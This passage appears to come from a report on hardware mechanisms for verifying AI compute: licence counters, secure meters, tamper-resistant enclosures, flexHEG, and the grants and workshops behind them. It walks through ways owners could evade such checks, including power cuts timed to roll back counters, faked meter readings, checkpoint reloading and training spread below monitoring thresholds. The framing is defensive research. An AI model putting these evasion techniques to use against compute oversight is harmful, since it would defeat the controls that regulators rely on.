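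The other experimental paper, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), tested whether a GPU's own readings can expose disguised training. The third paper proposed a "Secure Gateway Device" to tap every wire into and out of a data centre. As MIRI describes it, the device removes hidden channels from the traffic and sends hashes (short fingerprints of the data) off-site. Auditors can later ask the owner to send selected inputs again and check that the hashes match. Comparing hashes can't catch secrets carried by timing or analogue signals, so the device is meant to erase those too. Side-channel researchers could test whether a prototype does this.

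In a fourth MIRI paper, Rahman simulated training spread across many small groups of chips and found that less than $4 billion of hardware could exceed 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold in current regulation, without any group being large enough to trigger monitoring. A tamper-proof meter on registered clusters wouldn't detect such a run if the small groups never had to register.

MIRI's remaining papers were conceptual. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) listed 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and said that some were not ready to use.

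*Cove*, a paper at ICML 2026, presents reusable parts for audits among parties that distrust one another, so that each new audit doesn't need its own protocol. Its open-source version runs on a TEE in Intel processors. Like the Cambridge prototype, it relies on the protection that a hardware researcher would be asked to break.

### A map, a citation and the question of credit

An agenda is useful to newcomers even if its problems are vague. A doctoral student who knows about tamper sensors may not know that anyone wants one for an AI data centre. The agenda shows where such a sensor would fit, and the student can cite it in a grant application as evidence that someone outside the laboratory cares about the answer. Funders can use it too. In its summary, interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* calls hardware mechanisms "largely unproven" for governance purposes and recommends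 open funding calls that draw on established expertise in neighbouring fields.

A workshop paper at ICML does much less for that student's career, because a hiring committee in hardware security will look for papers at CHES or IEEE S&P. Authors can usually expand a workshop paper and submit it elsewhere, so presenting one requires little more than time and airfare. But a hardware researcher could spend the same week at a meeting where colleagues would spot a flaw in the experiment. The organisers can also focus only so much on chips, since ICML chooses its workshops partly by how well they fit the conference.

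The objection is weaker for people whose work falls between the two fields. Cankaya's work on rounding and the Cambridge group's work on audits suited a machine-learning conference because they concerned how models are run. The objection is strongest for work on anti-tamper enclosures and physical attacks on TEEs, where the agenda most needed outsiders.

On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* alongside IEEE S&P rather than ICML. The workshop's page listed hardware-security researchers among the intended audience, and more than 100 researchers and engineers came. Shahin Tajik, a hardware-security academic at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, spoke about detecting tampering through the physical properties of AI hardware. The programme was made up of talks, posters, demonstrations and discussions, so it probably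 added even less to participants' publication lists than the ICML workshops did. But many people with the right skills were already there for the main conference, and the organisers offered them quick research grants with a deadline three weeks later.

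## The August 2024 workshop that made hardware-security academics co-authors

On 15 August 2024, the Center for AI Safety, the US nonprofit that later co-hosted the May 2026 AViD workshop, held a much smaller meeting on related questions. According to its review of the year, 14 of the 20 participants were professors who specialised in hardware security (Center for AI Safety, 2024). RAND's workshop four months earlier doesn't appear to have included academics.

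The organisers planned to publish a white paper on the findings in early 2025. It came out that May as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, and six of its ten authors were hardware-security academics.

The Center for AI Safety probably paid for the workshop as well as organising it. Neither the center nor O'Gara and colleagues named a sponsor, although in the same review the center credited Schmidt Sciences with supporting one of its prize competitions. The professors apparently received a day of discussion and the chance to become co-authors, but no research grant.

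Ten participants who didn't help write the paper are thanked in it for their part in the discussion. They included Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, two of the three people who wrote the CNAS report, and several well-known hardware-security academics, such as Patrick Schaumont and Berk Sunar of Worcester Polytechnic Institute.

The three joint first authors came from AI governance. Aidan O'Gara was a doctoral student in AI governance at Oxford and a programme officer at the funder Longview Philanthropy, and Will Hodgkins was a programme director at the Center for AI Safety. Gabriel Kulp, who worked on the RAND report, was also doing a doctorate at Oregon State University, where one of the six academics taught. The fourth author, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, had already designed an offline licensing scheme.

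### What the six had worked on

Vincent Immler, the Oregon State professor, had presented a battery-free tamper-protecting envelope at HOST in 2018. Shivam Bhasin of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Stjepan Picek of Radboud University in the Netherlands had worked together on side channels. They and two colleagues showed at USENIX Security in 2019 that an attacker could work out a neural network's architecture from a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

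Aydin Aysu leads a hardware-security laboratory at North Carolina State University. In *Statement of Research Interests*, Aysu (2024) aims to make AI systems secure and to use AI to protect hardware. Kanad Basu of the University of Texas at Dallas had studied whether a processor's performance counters could reveal malware. Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland had worked on logic locking, which adds extra gates to a circuit so that it computes correctly only with a secret key.

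These backgrounds were useful for the job. An offline licence works like a lock, its meter is a modified performance counter, and a side channel might reveal the key to the owner. O'Gara and colleagues don't say who wrote which part, but they cite Immler's envelope when discussing enclosures and the 2019 side-channel paper when discussing attacks.

They also use "tamper-proof" more carefully than most policy writers do, reserving it for measures that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat. Hardware that some relevant attackers could still afford to defeat is only tamper-resistant. Calling an enclosure tamper-proof therefore requires deciding who might attack it and how much they would spend.

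### A licence counter that survives a power cut

RAND had proposed licences that expire, and Petrie had suggested numbering them so that a chip could reject old ones. Both ideas need a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The paper's chapter on components covers what happens to such a counter when the owner cuts the power.

If a chip has accepted licence number 7, which allows 100 hours of use, it must store both the licence number and the number of hours used. An owner who can erase either record can use the chip for longer than the licence allows.

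The chip can keep a running count in its fast working memory, but that memory loses its contents without power. Flash memory keeps them, but writing to it is slow and wears it out. A flash cell that survives 100,000 writes would last about 28 hours if the chip saved the count every second, and about 11 years if it saved the count every hour. O'Gara and colleagues suggest an hourly save.

The owner can exploit this. If the flash memory holds a count of 40 hours and the owner runs the chip for 59 minutes before cutting the power, the chip reads 40 hours again when it restarts, and the 59 minutes are never counted. The owner could repeat this to use a 100-hour licence for as long as the chip lasts, losing only the time spent restarting.

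One defence is a capacitor that holds enough charge to copy the latest count into flash when the power fails. A small one is enough. If the copy takes 2 milliseconds at 50 milliwatts, it uses 100 microjoules, and a 100-microfarad capacitor releases 180 microjoules as its voltage falls from 3.3 to 2.7 volts. But an owner might remove the capacitor, or time the power cut so that the chip saves a garbled number. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about power cuts timed this way. They also suggest putting the flash memory inside a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, which would make glitches harder to inject.

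The chip could instead round its count up every time it starts. In the example, it would change the stored 40 hours to 41 and check that the new value was saved in flash before doing any work. The owner's 59 stolen minutes would then count as an hour. Honest owners could also lose up to an hour of their licence with each crash, but a chip that restarted once a week would lose at most 0.6% of its time.

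Rounding up doesn't work for an exact count of something that increases very quickly, such as arithmetic operations, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest hourly saves plus a capacitor as a compromise. A licence doesn't need an exact count, so a designer could also round up in case the capacitor failed.

The licence number changes much less often, so it can be recorded more permanently. The chip can burn one tiny fuse for each licence it accepts, and winding the count back would then mean repairing fuses inside the chip. Ten years of monthly licences would take only 120 fuses. This method wouldn't work for counting operations, because an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of them a second.

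O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip reject any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. Read literally, this rule would let the owner reload licence 7 after using it up, so the chip must also reject an equal number.

When licence 8 arrives, the chip should burn the fuse before it grants the new hours. If it granted the hours first, the owner could cut the power between the two steps and end up with 100 new hours and a licence that still looked unused. Burning the fuse first means an honest owner could lose a licence if the power failed between the steps. The regulator could replace it, but should ask for a signed meter reading first, because a dishonest owner could falsely claim the same failure.

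### Meters, clocks and batteries

Users can reset the performance counters on today's AI chips, but a secure meter would allow a reset only when authorised, such as at a licence renewal. Petrie favoured counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. O'Gara and colleagues see some advantage in using several meters, because a cheating owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. If the arithmetic meter had barely moved while energy use and memory traffic looked like those of a busy training run, a regulator would have good reason to suspect the arithmetic reading.

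Even with a secure meter, an owner who can change the reading on its way to the circuit that signs it can get a genuine signature on a false number. Designers therefore have to protect the connections between components as well as the components themselves.

CNAS had proposed to use a TEE for this kind of reporting. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a simpler design might be enough, with secure meters connected to a small cryptographic module that only encrypts, decrypts, signs and checks signatures. A TEE has to run arbitrary programs, and its encryption may slow AI work. The small module has less to attack, and engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that certain attacks on it are impossible. But it couldn't run an auditor's test on a model, which is one of the main reasons to use a TEE.

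Owners could also save up licences that limit only the amount of work. An owner who used a chip lightly for a year could keep the unused licences and run the chip hard for months after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that the owner couldn't slow down or stop. If the clock ran 10% slow, a 30-day licence would last 33 days.

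Keeping that clock accurate is hard because the owner controls the room's temperature and the chip's power supply. O'Gara and colleagues propose a clock that constantly corrects for temperature and pressure, and perhaps deletes the chip's keys if its sensors detect abnormal conditions. The deletion mechanism would have to tolerate ordinary accidents, so that a data centre doesn't lose all its chips when its cooling fails on a hot day.

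Clocks and tamper sensors also have to keep running while the chip is being shipped or stored, so the enclosure needs a battery. A 220 milliamp-hour coin cell could run a clock that draws 5 microamps for about five years. That is longer than the roughly three-year working life O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip, but powering the sensors too would drain the battery sooner.

An attacker might then target the battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest several layers of batteries, with large ones outside the protected boundary and small ones inside. Removing an outer battery would start a countdown on the inner one, long enough for a technician to fit a replacement. If nobody did, the inner battery would trigger the tamper response. This might delete the key the chip needs to start, blow fuses that hold its calibration settings, or ignite a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's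 surface.

An enclosure that acts as a PUF, like Immler's, can protect a key without a battery. The chip measures the enclosure at start-up and derives its key from the result, so if someone has drilled through the enclosure while the power was off, the chip gets the wrong key. But the enclosure can't keep time, so a licence with an expiry date would still need a battery or a trustworthy source of time outside the chip.

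### A survey without an experiment

O'Gara and colleagues surveyed open questions but didn't build or test any of these components. Their paper gives researchers a better starting point than the policy reports because it suggests how the parts might work and how an owner might attack them. They leave most of the numbers unspecified. For example, they ask which quantities a chip should meter but don't set an acceptable error or a budget for the attacker.

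Their advice on timing is also hard to reconcile with the component chapter. They see more promise in features that owners could add to existing chips than in major changes to chip design, which take years while the number of chips without any such mechanism keeps growing. But secure meters, protected memory and dedicated fuses would mostly require new silicon, which a university can't add to an Nvidia chip.

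For laboratories without a chipmaker's help, they suggest FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. A doctoral student could build the licence counter on an FPGA and cut its power thousands of times at slightly different moments to see whether the count ever went down. The experiment would show little about how an enclosure handles heat from a 700-watt accelerator, but the counter is probably a better first project.

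The paper appeared at the ICML workshop in July 2025, where O'Gara and colleagues had a ten-minute spotlight talk, and in *SuperIntelligence*, a journal about AI safety. Neither is an archival hardware or security venue. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), which reports a power-measurement experiment, cites the workshop version.

### What the authors did next

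As of December 2026, none of the six academics appears to have published an experiment on a governance mechanism, apart from Immler's work on enclosures, for which Oregon State received a separate grant.

Aysu's research came fairly close to the subject. In December 2024, Aysu and three others from the same university published *TPUXtract* in the journal linked to CHES. It describes an attack that extracts the design settings of a neural network from the accelerator running it. According to NC State, the team reported the weakness to Google, and the National Science Foundation supported the work. The workshop can't have contributed much to the paper, since it took place only four months earlier.

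A later paper that Aysu co-wrote, *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026), examines AI systems that look up private information about a user before they answer. It shows that shortcuts that make an accelerator faster can reveal this information to someone who only sends queries from outside. The paper is about stealing data and doesn't test a HEM, but it is a warning for anyone who wants auditors to test models on such chips without learning the owner's secrets.

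Aysu has kept a formal link with AI governance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists him as a faculty affiliate and as president of mithrilAI, a start-up developing secure AI hardware. A start-up might eventually do more for HEMs than another paper would, if it can persuade a chipmaker to use its designs.

Some of the other participants did go on to work on governance. Daniel Holcomb, one of the hardware-security academics who attended but didn't help to write the paper, co-wrote *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Withers turned to the risk that someone plants a back door in a chip before it leaves the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defences and finds none sufficient alone. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral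 outside bodies to verify them. It is another survey, though it fills a gap in the 2025 paper, which concentrates on what owners might do to a finished chip.

The Center for AI Safety also continued its work, and AViD drew five times as many people as the 2024 workshop. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions only one of the 2025 paper's ten authors, Kulp. Shahin Tajik spoke at AViD about detecting tampering. O'Gara and colleagues had already cited a method he developed with Schaumont and another colleague, which detects tampering through changes in a system's electrical properties.

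Few experiments followed the workshop, which isn't surprising. A professor can comment on a draft between other duties, but an experiment takes a student, equipment and perhaps two years of funding, and the workshop seems to have offered none of these. But it gave governance researchers and hardware specialists a shared list of problems and put them in touch with one another before the larger grants arrived.

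### The Shonan seminar of September 2026

Bhasin and Picek took the idea of HEMs to their own field in a small way. With Kota Yoshida of AIST, a Japanese research institute, they organised a seminar at the Shonan Village Center in Japan from 14 to 17 September 2026. NII Shonan Meeting's description of the seminar, *Cutting-edge AI and Hardware Security*, is mainly about using AI to attack and defend hardware, but one sentence says that HEMs can support responsible AI development, in nearly the same words as the 2025 paper's abstract.

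None of the 13 listed topics is about HEMs, though a few are close, such as weaknesses in AI accelerators and hardware roots of trust for AI applications. The organisers planned to survey participants about three months before the workshop and build discussions around the problems they raised, which would have let participants propose HEMs.

Even the main subject matters for HEM designers. The organisers warn that AI can learn to predict the keys that some PUFs produce, and that AI-assisted side-channel attacks may overcome established defences. A governance chip might have to keep its key secret from its owner for several years while these attacks improve. Designers who test a PUF or a signing circuit only against 2024 attack methods could therefore overestimate how long it will stay secure.

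## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $4.1 million round for hardware guarantees

The Center for AI Safety had offered hardware-security academics a day of discussion and a chance to become co-authors. In the autumn of 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, offered money for prototypes of one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). About three-quarters of the $4.1 million went to companies.

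### From a memo to a three-part report

The original concept came from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set two main requirements. Even expert physical tampering should not bypass a chip's checks without ruining the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo invited funders to reuse its wording in their funding calls, though it was not a funding call itself.

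*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report dated 23 August 2024, described a possible design and assessed it against 18 objectives. Petrie and Aarne wrote it with Dalrymple and his ARIA colleague Nora Ammann. The four were confident that some version would work, but not that it could be secure enough at an acceptable cost.

ARIA commissioned a fuller report in three parts, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and the remaining part covers international agreements.

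In the interim report, any tampering would permanently disable the chip. The 2025 version made this optional, and tamper evidence would be enough if the parties only wanted to verify how chips had been used. The idea had also become less tied to one device. In a talk that February, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) presented it as a set of security requirements for hardware. Ammann and Dalrymple later included the same enclosure and processor in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

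### How a flexHEG would work

Suppose several countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. A flexHEG would need four things to enforce this: a processor that checks the rule, reliable access to the AI chip's data, protection against tampering, and a way to change the rule later.

The guarantee processor, a small computer next to the AI chip, does the checking. At the end of a training run, it signs a certificate that training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The owner can show this to an inspector without revealing the model, the data or the exact count. A separate processor is easier to audit than the AI chip because its makers can publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Auditors could then compare the design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers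 and accept the majority result when they disagree.

The guarantee processor is far slower than the AI chip, so it can only repeat a sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 multiprocessors on a chip from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. It could then recheck roughly one calculation in 192. An owner who falsified a single calculation would probably go undetected, but one who falsified 1,000 would have only a (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of escaping detection, or about 0.5%. This assumes the owner can't predict which calculations the processor will recheck.

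The guarantee processor also needs genuine data. If it sits in a spare slot of the server, the owner may be able to feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, which places a flexHEG component on the only path for data and instructions into the AI chip. The processor can then monitor this traffic and block any computation that breaks a rule, without relying on the chip's internal workings.

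An interlock closer to the chip has to handle more data. It should also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power that would take if dedicated circuits didn't do the work:

| Traffic | Data per second | Share of computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| To neighbouring chips | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
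| To the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

They favour the last of these places, with the interlock in the network card. An outside team has a better chance of modifying a network card than an Nvidia chip, and Amazon already puts its own cards in Nvidia's racks. But the 72 chips in one of those racks also exchange data over faster links that bypass the network card. To check that traffic, the guarantee processor would have to read the chips' memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might fake those readings.

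Petrie and Aarne's scheme counts operations across many chips without counting any twice. Each interlock keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and sends the list along with the data. The receiver changes an entry only if the new number is higher. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A then has 2,000 listed for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. If each chip kept only one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The list would take up about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is little compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

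An owner could still save a half-trained model, reload it as if it were new data and restart the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the chips wait, perhaps three months, before accepting data without an audited explanation. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take ten runs, with more than two years of waiting in total.

The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Drilling through a conductive mesh in the walls would change the mesh's electrical properties, and a separate circuit would then erase the keys. The chip's heat has to escape through the same walls. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that 700 watts from a chip of 820 square millimetres would pass through 2 centimetres of copper with a temperature difference of 42 °C, so the chip would reach an acceptable 62 °C in a room at 20 °C. But solid copper can't detect a drill,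 and any sensor layer in the heat's path would make the chip hotter. Their other ideas included a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat on at the wall, and metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe.

Repairs are also awkward. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. With one chip per enclosure, technicians could replace the whole unit. A sealed rack would be quicker to design, but it would need spare chips inside, and an attacker who got in would have access to every chip.

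Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into the best existing enclosures. The aim is to make each break-in so expensive that nobody would want to repeat it thousands of times. If an attempt cost $50,000 and half of all attempts wrecked the chip, an attacker who wanted 20,000 usable chips would need 40,000 attempts, at a total cost of $2 billion. These figures are illustrative because Petrie and Aarne found the real cost per chip hard to estimate. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software could be much worse, because an attacker might exploit it on every chip at little extra cost.

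Changing the rule takes a software update that several parties have signed. For example, if six countries run the agreement and any four can approve a change, each guarantee processor holds the public keys of all six. It checks the signatures on an update, ignores duplicates and any made with other keys, and installs the update once it has four valid signatures. An update can also change who votes and how many votes are needed.

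Owners might refuse an update they didn't like. To prevent this, the chip could require a new licence every three months, and each licence would specify the oldest software version allowed. But if four of the six countries also had to sign the licences, any three could refuse and stop every chip. To reduce the risk of abuse, the interim report proposes a permanent fallback that enforces only a basic rule, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. However, the countries couldn't fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation.

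### The call for prototypes

In its call for applications, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants to read at least the memo, and preferably the interim report. The extended deadline was 6 October 2024, about six weeks after the date of the interim report. The Fund expected to distribute $1 million to $4 million and to award the grants by the end of December.

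The fund wanted convincing, documented prototypes within 12 months. It set the goal in technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (the basic principle has been observed) to 9 (the technology has been proven in use). Most components would start between level 2, an idea on paper, and level 4, a part that works in a laboratory. They were to reach level 6 or 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The memo's target had been higher, at level 7 or above.

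A year is very short for this work. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues expected the whole research and development effort to take several years. A single component could take less time. The Fund offered possible bonuses for finishing by agreed dates and asked applicants how they would use extra money to deliver sooner.

The call was otherwise broad. Applicants could propose a design on paper, a component, a complete system, an attempt to break someone else's design, or a challenge to the assumptions behind flexHEG. This gave hardware-security academics, many of whom specialise in attacks, several ways to take part. Individuals, charities and companies could apply, but the Fund could pay individuals and companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

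Grantees had to release their results as open source by default. The Fund allowed some exceptions, notably for tamper-evident components that might work less well if attackers knew the design.

Applicants had to propose clear conditions for completing their projects. The Fund gave two examples of deliverables. One was a working prototype with a demonstration video, the software and circuit diagrams, and an account of how the team built it, such as a post on the electronics website Hackaday. The other was a report with a detailed technical design, or a critique and revision of an existing one.

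Neither example was a peer-reviewed paper, so an engineer at a company could meet the Fund's terms with ordinary work. Grantees were free to publish, and a university group might well get a paper out of a successful prototype, but writing it would be extra work for the academics. The 12-month limit also suited companies with engineers already on staff better than professors who still had to recruit a student.

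### Who received the money

Four people, two of whom chose to remain anonymous, assessed the applications. Each estimated the value of giving each applicant more money, and each donor decided how much to rely on each assessor. The Fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one assessor was excited about, so an unusual proposal has a better chance than it would if the scores were averaged.

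The donors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies; and Blake Borgeson, a technology entrepreneur. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published these recommended grants, in thousands of dollars:

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amodo Design | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
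| Earendil, Security Layers Project | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| TamperSec | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
| University of Southern California | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| Oregon State University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
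| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| **Total** | **2,699** | **1,000** | **400** | **4,099** |

The three companies received $3.03 million, or 74% of the total. The universities and Mila received $1.05 million, or about 25%. The remaining $22,000 went to the Center for AI Safety.

All of Tallinn's money went to the companies. Borgeson gave $333,000 to complete the companies' total and the other $67,000 to the universities and Mila. FLI gave nothing to companies and paid $979,000, or 94%, of the $1.045 million that went to the universities and Mila. The Fund doesn't explain the split. The reason may have been partly administrative, since FLI is itself a nonprofit and charities often find it simpler to give to universities than to businesses. Without FLI, academic hardware research would have received very little from this round.

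These are recommendations, and the Fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons. Because it listed every grant as "general support", only the names of Earendil's two projects give any clue to what a recipient had promised to build. The completion conditions the Fund required would be in the applications or the grant agreements.

Hardware-security professors from Oregon State and Worcester Polytechnic attended the Center for AI Safety's workshop seven weeks before the deadline. The academic groups used their grants for work that included published experiments.

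The round was too small to pay for a complete flexHEG, though the Fund could reasonably hope for several good components. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne outlined a development programme of $10 million to $100 million with four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor, a reliable record of the chips' computations, and software to check that record against the rules. Their estimates for the four total 50 to 90 person-years or more, not counting the work of combining the parts. If a person-year costs $200,000, $4.1 million buys about 20.

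### What the companies have produced

When the Fund opened its round, a team was already building a demonstration prototype. According to the interim report, it used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team meant it to give other researchers something to improve on, not to satisfy all the security requirements. By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, a flexHEG prototype was taking detailed power measurements. Power readings are useful because an owner can't easily falsify them without making physical changes. But a device that measures power from outside is much simpler than an interlock, which has to handle all the chip's data without slowing it down.

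Amodo Design, an engineering company, received the largest grant. In June 2026 it published a technical note on verification algorithms. A commenter on the forum post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* recommended the note as recent work on checking both training and inference. The note is closer to the software half of Petrie and Aarne's programme than to the enclosure. It came out about 18 months after the Fund expected to award its grants, so other money may have paid for it. Amodo also rents test equipment to governance researchers.

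Earendil's Standards Infrastructure Project addressed a gap that Petrie and colleagues later described as a bottleneck. Governments that wanted to require tamper protection for AI chips had no suitable standard to cite. A regulator may need such a standard before it can use any prototype, even though standards are slow to produce and unexciting to demonstrate.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, described tests of blowing up a chip in response to tampering. The speaker, listed only as Mehmet, thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for financial support but did not name a company. The subject would fit Earendil's Security Layers Project, but the acknowledgement doesn't show which grant paid for the tests.

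Earlier proposals for destroying a chip relied on special materials that would complicate manufacturing, such as nanothermite, which burns very hot when a small current ignites it. Mehmet instead used a type of commercial detonator that costs about $9 and that the oil industry uses in wells. A licensed explosives company carried out the tests on Nvidia's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016.

The results depended heavily on where the explosive was. Of eight set-ups, four destroyed or shattered the chip, one knocked it off its board, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. Of the six that used only a detonator, two pulverised the chip. In one of these, the detonator was inside a hole in the GPU's heatsink, the arrangement most like a possible product. A detonator on top of the heatsink did nothing.

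This is a real experiment with published failures, so it is more informative than another argument that self-destruction should be feasible. However, the results list only one test of each set-up, so they don't support the speaker's claim that the method is reliable. Mehmet also called the approach suitable for immediate deployment, but left developing and certifying a safe container to future work. The tests didn't include a tamper sensor connected to the detonator, so they don't show whether the detonator would go off before an attacker could cut the wire.

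Safety is the larger obstacle. The Fund's call had asked for ways to disable chips without creating significant new hazards, and it is hard to see how a data centre full of detonators would meet that requirement. In a large cluster, even rare false alarms from the tamper sensors would cause regular explosions. Priorities had also shifted by the time of the talk. Four months earlier, Petrie and Aarne had recommended starting with tamper evidence, which doesn't require self-destruction. Detonators might still suit small numbers of very valuable chips, or chips in transit, where the owner would rather lose the hardware than the keys.

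### TamperSec and the enclosure work by Happel

TamperSec, which received $461,000, works on the part of the design closest to traditional hardware security. It develops enclosures for AI hardware that are meant to stop attackers from stealing data or model weights, or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. jonathan h advertised on the forum LessWrong for an electronic engineer, an embedded-systems engineer and a business development lead. The electronics work included designing sensor layers to detect tampering. The business role suggests that the company wanted customers as well as grants, a sensible aim, since AI developers already have a commercial reason to protect their models from theft.

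The same writer argued in a comment that attackers could modify an H100's circuits with existing equipment. He wrote that a focused beam of gallium ions can make changes as small as about 7 nanometres, while the chip's smallest features measure 9 to 12. The comparison is only rough, because he took the chip's feature sizes from Claude and named the wrong manufacturing process for the H100. Still, his argument explains why the company puts its sensors around the chip. If an attacker can edit the circuits once they are exposed, it is safer to detect the attack before the beam reaches them.

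The writer is evidently Jonathan Happel, whom Petrie and colleagues thanked in their 2025 overview. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which describes the Secure Gateway Device, cites "Happel, 2026" on securing AI hardware against tampering. The full entry leads to TamperSec's website, though the short citation could be mistaken for a reference to a research paper on enclosures.

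The work therefore came from a company that this round supported. The grant probably helped pay for the enclosures, although it was for "general support" rather than a particular design. The citation is evidence that TamperSec is developing a product, but not that anyone has tested it and published the results.

TamperSec may also have good reason to keep details private. The Fund was willing to waive its open-source rule for components like its sensors, and established makers of secure enclosures publish little about theirs. Secrecy might slow an attacker, but it is a problem for flexHEG, which rival governments are supposed to trust because they can inspect the design. TamperSec could let selected laboratories attack its enclosures under confidentiality agreements. A customer might accept their findings, but a foreign government would probably want to choose the laboratory itself.

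## What the universities funded in that round published

The flexHEG round recommended $1,016,000 for three university projects: one at the University of Southern California, one at Oregon State, and a joint one at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. One clear result is a 2026 study in which researchers at WPI and UMass Amherst examined how an outsider could tell whether a GPU is busy.

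It is less clear what the grants paid for, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund named no investigators or projects. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that the institute, the universities' main donor, took part in the round, but it doesn't describe the projects either. At two of the universities, the researchers' specialities suggest who the recipients were.

### University of Southern California

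The largest university grant, $512,000, is the hardest to trace because neither funder has named the investigator and no publication has a confirmed link to it. The project may still have succeeded, since the Fund didn't require a paper. But other researchers can't find its results to test them, and anyone judging whether the academic grants worked has to leave out half the money.

In a later round, in the spring of 2025, the University of Southern California could submit only one application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for about $400,000 with a chance of more, according to the university's *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*. Faculty members had to apply internally by 28 March, five weeks before the Fund's own deadline. The round covered many kinds of AI projects, so a hardware-security professor might have had to beat colleagues from several departments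 before the Fund saw the proposal.

### Oregon State and the battery-free envelope

Vincent Immler is the most likely recipient of Oregon State's $271,000. He is one of the six hardware-security academics who co-wrote the 2025 paper on HEMs, and he specializes in the enclosure, the part of flexHEG that most needs new hardware. According to Oregon State University's *Vincent Immler*, his paper on an anti-tamper envelope won the best paper award at HOST in 2018, and he later worked on cryptanalysis for a German government agency. In *Vincent Immler*, he lists both high-performance computing and anti-tamper mechanisms among his interests, a useful combination for this problem.

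Neither profile mentions the grant, though, and the university had at least one other possible recipient. Gabriel Kulp, a doctoral student there, has studied how to detect AI training from a GPU's power draw, so the grant may not have funded work on enclosures.

Hardware designers have used enclosures for decades because protecting every chip in a device separately is slow and expensive. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018), a review by Johannes Obermaier and Immler, explains that traditional enclosures need a battery to keep their sensors running. The battery adds weight, makes the device less robust and complicates shipping. Immler and colleagues' envelope needs no battery because the enclosure itself is the source of the key.

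The envelope wraps around the whole device and contains a fine mesh of electrodes. At start-up, a small evaluation unit inside checks for broken electrodes and short circuits. If there are none, it measures the capacitances of the mesh, meaning how much charge the electrodes hold at a given voltage. Using the mesh as a physically unclonable function (PUF), the unit converts these values into a key, which it uses to decrypt and authenticate the device's firmware.

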